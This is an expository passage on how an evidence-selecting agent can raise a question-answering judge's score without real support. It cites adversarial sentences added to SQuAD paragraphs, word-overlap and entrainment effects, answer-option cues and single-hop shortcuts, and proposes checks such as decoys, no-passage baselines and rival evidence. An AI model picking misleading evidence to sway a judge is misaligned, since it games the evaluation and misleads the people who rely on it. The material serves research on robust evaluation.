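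A search agent can select a sentence that raises the question-answering model's probability of an answer without supporting that answer. The model may treat a statement about one thing as a statement about another, or its probability may rise because the sentence shares words with the answer. The model may also have assigned the answer a high probability before it was given any evidence, so that almost any sentence would score well. Or the sentence may give only part of the reason for the answer, and the model may fill in the rest by guessing. These causes overlap, but they require different checks.

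### Misleading sentences already in the passage

One RACE question asks for an earlier name of Yueyang Tower, a historic building in China. The options are South Tower, Xianmei Tower, Sanzui Tower and Baling Tower. South Tower is correct, because the passage says that a general rebuilt the tower under that name. For each option, Perez and colleagues found a sentence that made the judge choose it. The sentences for Xianmei Tower and Sanzui Tower don't support those answers, because the passage uses those names only for two pavilions.

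Baling Tower is also wrong, but the passage contains a reason for choosing it. The city's old name was Baling Jun, so a reader who saw only the sentence giving that name might well guess that the tower shared it.

Perez and colleagues suggest showing the judge evidence for rival answers at the same time, so that good evidence can outweigh misleading evidence. They report that the judge answered correctly when it saw all four sentences together. (Their caption calls the correct answer B, which is Xianmei Tower, but the tick in their list of options is beside South Tower and the passage agrees, so the letter appears to be a slip.)

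An earlier experiment with deliberately misleading sentences shows that this check can fail. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. One model then changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. A program made these sentences by altering the question's names, numbers and other key words, attaching a fake answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the right answer. From up to five approved versions, Jia and Liang kept the one that made the model's answer worst.

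Adding a sentence to the paragraph lowered the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was a random approved version. All the models predate BERT, but the result still suggests that rival evidence can mislead a model even when the paragraph contains the sentence with the right answer. It was easier for the Yueyang sentences to raise the judge's probability of the answer, because the judge saw no other evidence.

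The Yueyang passage, however, describes the pavilions with no intent to fool a model. Whoever wrote the exam question apparently borrowed the pavilions' names for the wrong options, so an agent can raise the probability of a wrong option just by selecting the sentence that contains the borrowed name. Such misleading selections are probably common in exam collections, where wrong options often reuse words from the passage. Learned agents may avoid some of them.

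Another check is to show the selected sentence to a second judge. Jia and Liang tested how well this might work by choosing additions against one model and trying them on another. Besides readable sentences, they used strings of ten words that a search had put together without regard to grammar. The table gives F1 for two of their models:

| Text added to the paragraph | Match-LSTM | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
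| None | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| Sentence chosen to fool Match-LSTM | 27.3 | 40.3 |
| Sentence chosen to fool BiDAF | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| Word string chosen to fool Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 57.1 |
| Word string chosen to fool BiDAF | 58.4 | 4.8 |

A second judge would catch many of the word strings, which work far better on the model they were made for, but it would miss most of the readable sentences, because statements that resemble the question without answering it mislead both models. An evidence agent's misleading selections are more like the readable sentences, since it quotes whole sentences from a passage.

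### Words that the sentence shares with the answer

Words can raise an answer's probability even when they don't form a meaningful sentence. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on ordinary exam questions, then added to each test passage a meaningless string of shuffled words from the question and its wrong options. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 34.5% on RACE's high-school questions and from 62.8% to 42.0% on DREAM. BERT had learned that the right option tends to share words with the passage, and the string gave the wrong options the same advantage.

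Models that generate text also tend to repeat words from their context, which *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls contextual entrainment. Any word in the context becomes more probable as output, even a random word unrelated to the question. These random words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and appearing in the context could make them 10 to 100 times more probable.

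Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement from words to sentences. They place a sentence c before a question and have the model score c itself as the reply:

entrainment of c = average over the tokens of c of [log p(token | c, q, earlier tokens) − log p(token | q, earlier tokens)]

For example, c might be "Paris is part of France" and the question might be which country Tokyo is in. The sentence doesn't answer the question, but it becomes a more probable reply. Liu and Chu found this effect across 26 models from seven families. In three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average entrainment was between 1.48 and 2.32, which makes each token roughly four to ten times as probable.

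When the models answered freely, a true statement about something else lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%, but the instruction-tuned version lost only 6.2 points. A false statement about the subject of the question lowered the base model's accuracy further, to 22.4%. That result is less relevant here, since a reader who trusts a passage saying that Tokyo is in France has good reason to answer "France". It matters more for evidence selection that instruction tuning protected the answers much better than the probabilities, because a judge can keep giving the right answer while its scores for other answers rise for no good reason.

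The problem persists in larger models. In Liu and Chu's tests with opinion statements, entrainment fell only from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Sentences that were only on a similar topic to the context gained more in larger models than in smaller ones. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured single words in older models of up to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the rise in score for a false answer stated in the context fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the rise for a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97.

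How much this affects evidence selection depends on how the answer is scored. Scoring the text of each option separately is the most affected method, because the selected sentence may contain the tokens being scored. Neither averaging over tokens instead of summing nor dividing by the total for all the options helps, and the division can magnify the effect. In an invented example, a model with no passage gives "South Tower" a probability of 0.001 and "Xianmei Tower" 0.0001. A sentence about the Xianmei Pavilion then makes the second answer 50 times more probable and leaves the first unchanged. The raw probability of "Xianmei Tower" is still only 0.005, but its share of the two options' total rises from 0.09 to 0.83.

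Scoring the letters A to D should be safer because the selected sentence does not contain the output being scored, and the prompt already contains the words of every option. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) describes both formats and notes that a model that scores options separately never receives them together. Entrainment affects counts of sampled answers to the extent that it changes what the model writes. The BERT judges of 2019 produce no text, so entrainment in this sense does not apply to them, though they can still match words, as in Si's experiment.

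A decoy, meaning a sentence that shares words but doesn't support the answer, can show how much of a gain in probability comes from the words alone. For Xianmei Tower, one could use "The Xianmei Pavilion is open on Sundays", which includes the name but gives no information about what the tower used to be called. If the decoy raises the probability as much as the selected sentence does, the gain is no reason to think that the selected sentence supports the answer.

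A decoy that has no effect is weaker evidence, because it may lack other words that affect the judge. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used a model's gradients to estimate which question words it relied on, and examined 1,000 of Jia and Liang's added sentences. Sentences that left out an important noun or adjective from the question fooled the model 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. For a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the model's answer, but a version that kept "Australia" did. A good decoy therefore needs the key words of both the question and the answer, without actually answering the question.

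Liu and Chu found another possible check for open models. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved entrainment and lowered accuracy on questions without context by 2.3 points. But in their tests the context never contained the right answer. The same heads might help a model quote a correct answer from a passage, in which case switching them off would also weaken the effect of genuine evidence.

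### Cues in the options

One RACE question about a passage on deserts asks which statement is not true. The correct answer is "there aren't any living things in the deserts". The other options say that humans are the greatest makers of deserts, that deserts have been growing quickly and that their size is always changing. The judge chose the correct option whichever sentence an agent selected. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the option's wording, since sweeping statements with phrases such as "never" or "there aren't any" are often false. They saw the same behaviour in several other questions with such cues. Because the judge already favours the correct option in these cases, a sentence can score highly without supporting it.

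The wording may be only part of the explanation, because BERT may also have learned that plants and animals live in deserts, which most people know without reading anything. The other agents also had no evidence that could support their answers. The passage confirms all three of their statements, and a sentence that repeats one of them is evidence against choosing it, so a careful reader would not have been persuaded either. Rewording the option as "Deserts are lifeless" would help to separate these explanations, because it keeps the meaning but removes the cue.

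The usual check is to test a baseline model without the passage. Perez and colleagues' BERT models scored between 36% and 40% on different parts of RACE this way, compared with 25% for guessing. Si and colleagues' model reached 51.5% on the high-school questions when trained without passages, and 45.3% when trained without passages or questions. A single baseline can therefore understate how much a model can infer from the options. A baseline also shows only which cues a model could use. Finding out whether a given judge uses them requires running that judge on the question without any sentences from the passage.

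A model that does better than chance without the passage is not necessarily relying on shallow cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options, without the question or any passage. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Written reasoning from three of the models included some shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but the models more often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. Because models do so well from the options alone, random guessing may not be the right standard for comparison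 (*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, 2026).

A second judge is a poor check for cues in the answer options because models trained on the same exams learn the same cues. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) tested 8,372 options from RACE on questions about other passages. Some, such as "all the above", scored higher than all four real options for about 80% of the questions. An irrelevant option, which said that the passage does not reveal how a film's story ends, did so for about a third. When it replaced one of the wrong options, the accuracy of the smaller BERT model fell from 61.4% to 38.1%. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa favored much the same options, with an average correlation of about 0.76. Such options did not lower the accuracy of twenty people who took a short version of the test.

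### One sentence where the question needs two

To answer one HotpotQA question, a model must give the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako Yokokala reserve protects. According to one paragraph, the reserve protects bonobos, and according to another, the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. Of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question, only the one with the former name is about an animal, so a model can find "pygmy chimpanzee" without any information about the reserve.

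Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, showed how often this works. Their BERT model read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from two of them, but it reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system they list. They also examined 100 questions in which one paragraph leads to the other, and judged that only 27 needed both. In 35 cases, one paragraph was enough because the irrelevant ones contained no other plausible answer. The question about the actress who played Corliss Archer is an example, since no other actress in its ten paragraphs had held a government post. Another 26 questions contained more detail than needed to find the answer, and eight needed only one step.

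Such a shortcut can lead an evidence agent to stop with only half the chain of evidence. The sentence about the pygmy chimpanzee may raise the judge's probability of the answer almost to 1, so adding the sentence about the reserve changes it very little. The selection then names the answer but never connects it to the question. Lee and colleagues trained their judge against this kind of guessing.

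The shortcut is sometimes reasonable. Graduate students who saw nine of the ten paragraphs, without the one that makes the connection, reached an F1 of 82.1, compared with 87.4 for those who saw all ten. They could rule out the alternatives because they had the irrelevant paragraphs. But then part of the support for the answer is that there are no other candidates, which no selected sentence can show.

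A good check is to add evidence for a rival answer, such as a sentence that gives the former name of another animal, and see whether the judge still ranks the bonobo first. If the bonobo's probability falls and the sentence about the reserve restores it, that sentence belongs in the evidence set.

It is hard to find rivals that are strong enough. When Min's group replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with the ones most likely to mislead their model, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on questions with similar paragraphs, its F1 recovered to 60.1, although it still read only one paragraph at a time. The new rivals had removed some shortcuts but left others, so a judge that passes the check may be using a different shortcut.

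### Searching for flaws on purpose

A sentence that raises the judge's probability of an answer but would not persuade a careful reader is poor evidence, but it does reveal a flaw in the judge. Assigning an agent to each wrong answer and having people review the sentences that most raise that answer's probability would produce a list of such flaws. Jia and Liang needed rules, fake answers and crowd workers to build their examples, whereas a search agent needs only the passage, and it selects ordinary text that the judge could encounter in use. The agent cannot find weaknesses that no sentence in the passage triggers, so the two methods complement each other.

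The flaw may be in the question itself. Balepur and colleagues describe a question that asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, chose the engine because it was the only one that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer from the options alone.

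If the flaw is in the judge, training the judge on examples of the flaw can help. Lin's group added an irrelevant but attractive option to every training question. The smaller BERT's accuracy then rose from 9.4% to 57.6% on questions where "A, B and C" replaced a wrong option, and fell by only 1.3 points on ordinary questions. The model also became less likely to choose attractive options it had not seen in training.

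Jia and Liang had less success. Training BiDAF on their added sentences raised its F1 on such examples from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names such as Jeff Dean. A repaired judge therefore needs a new search for sentences that fool it, because the old examples show only that it now resists the earlier methods.
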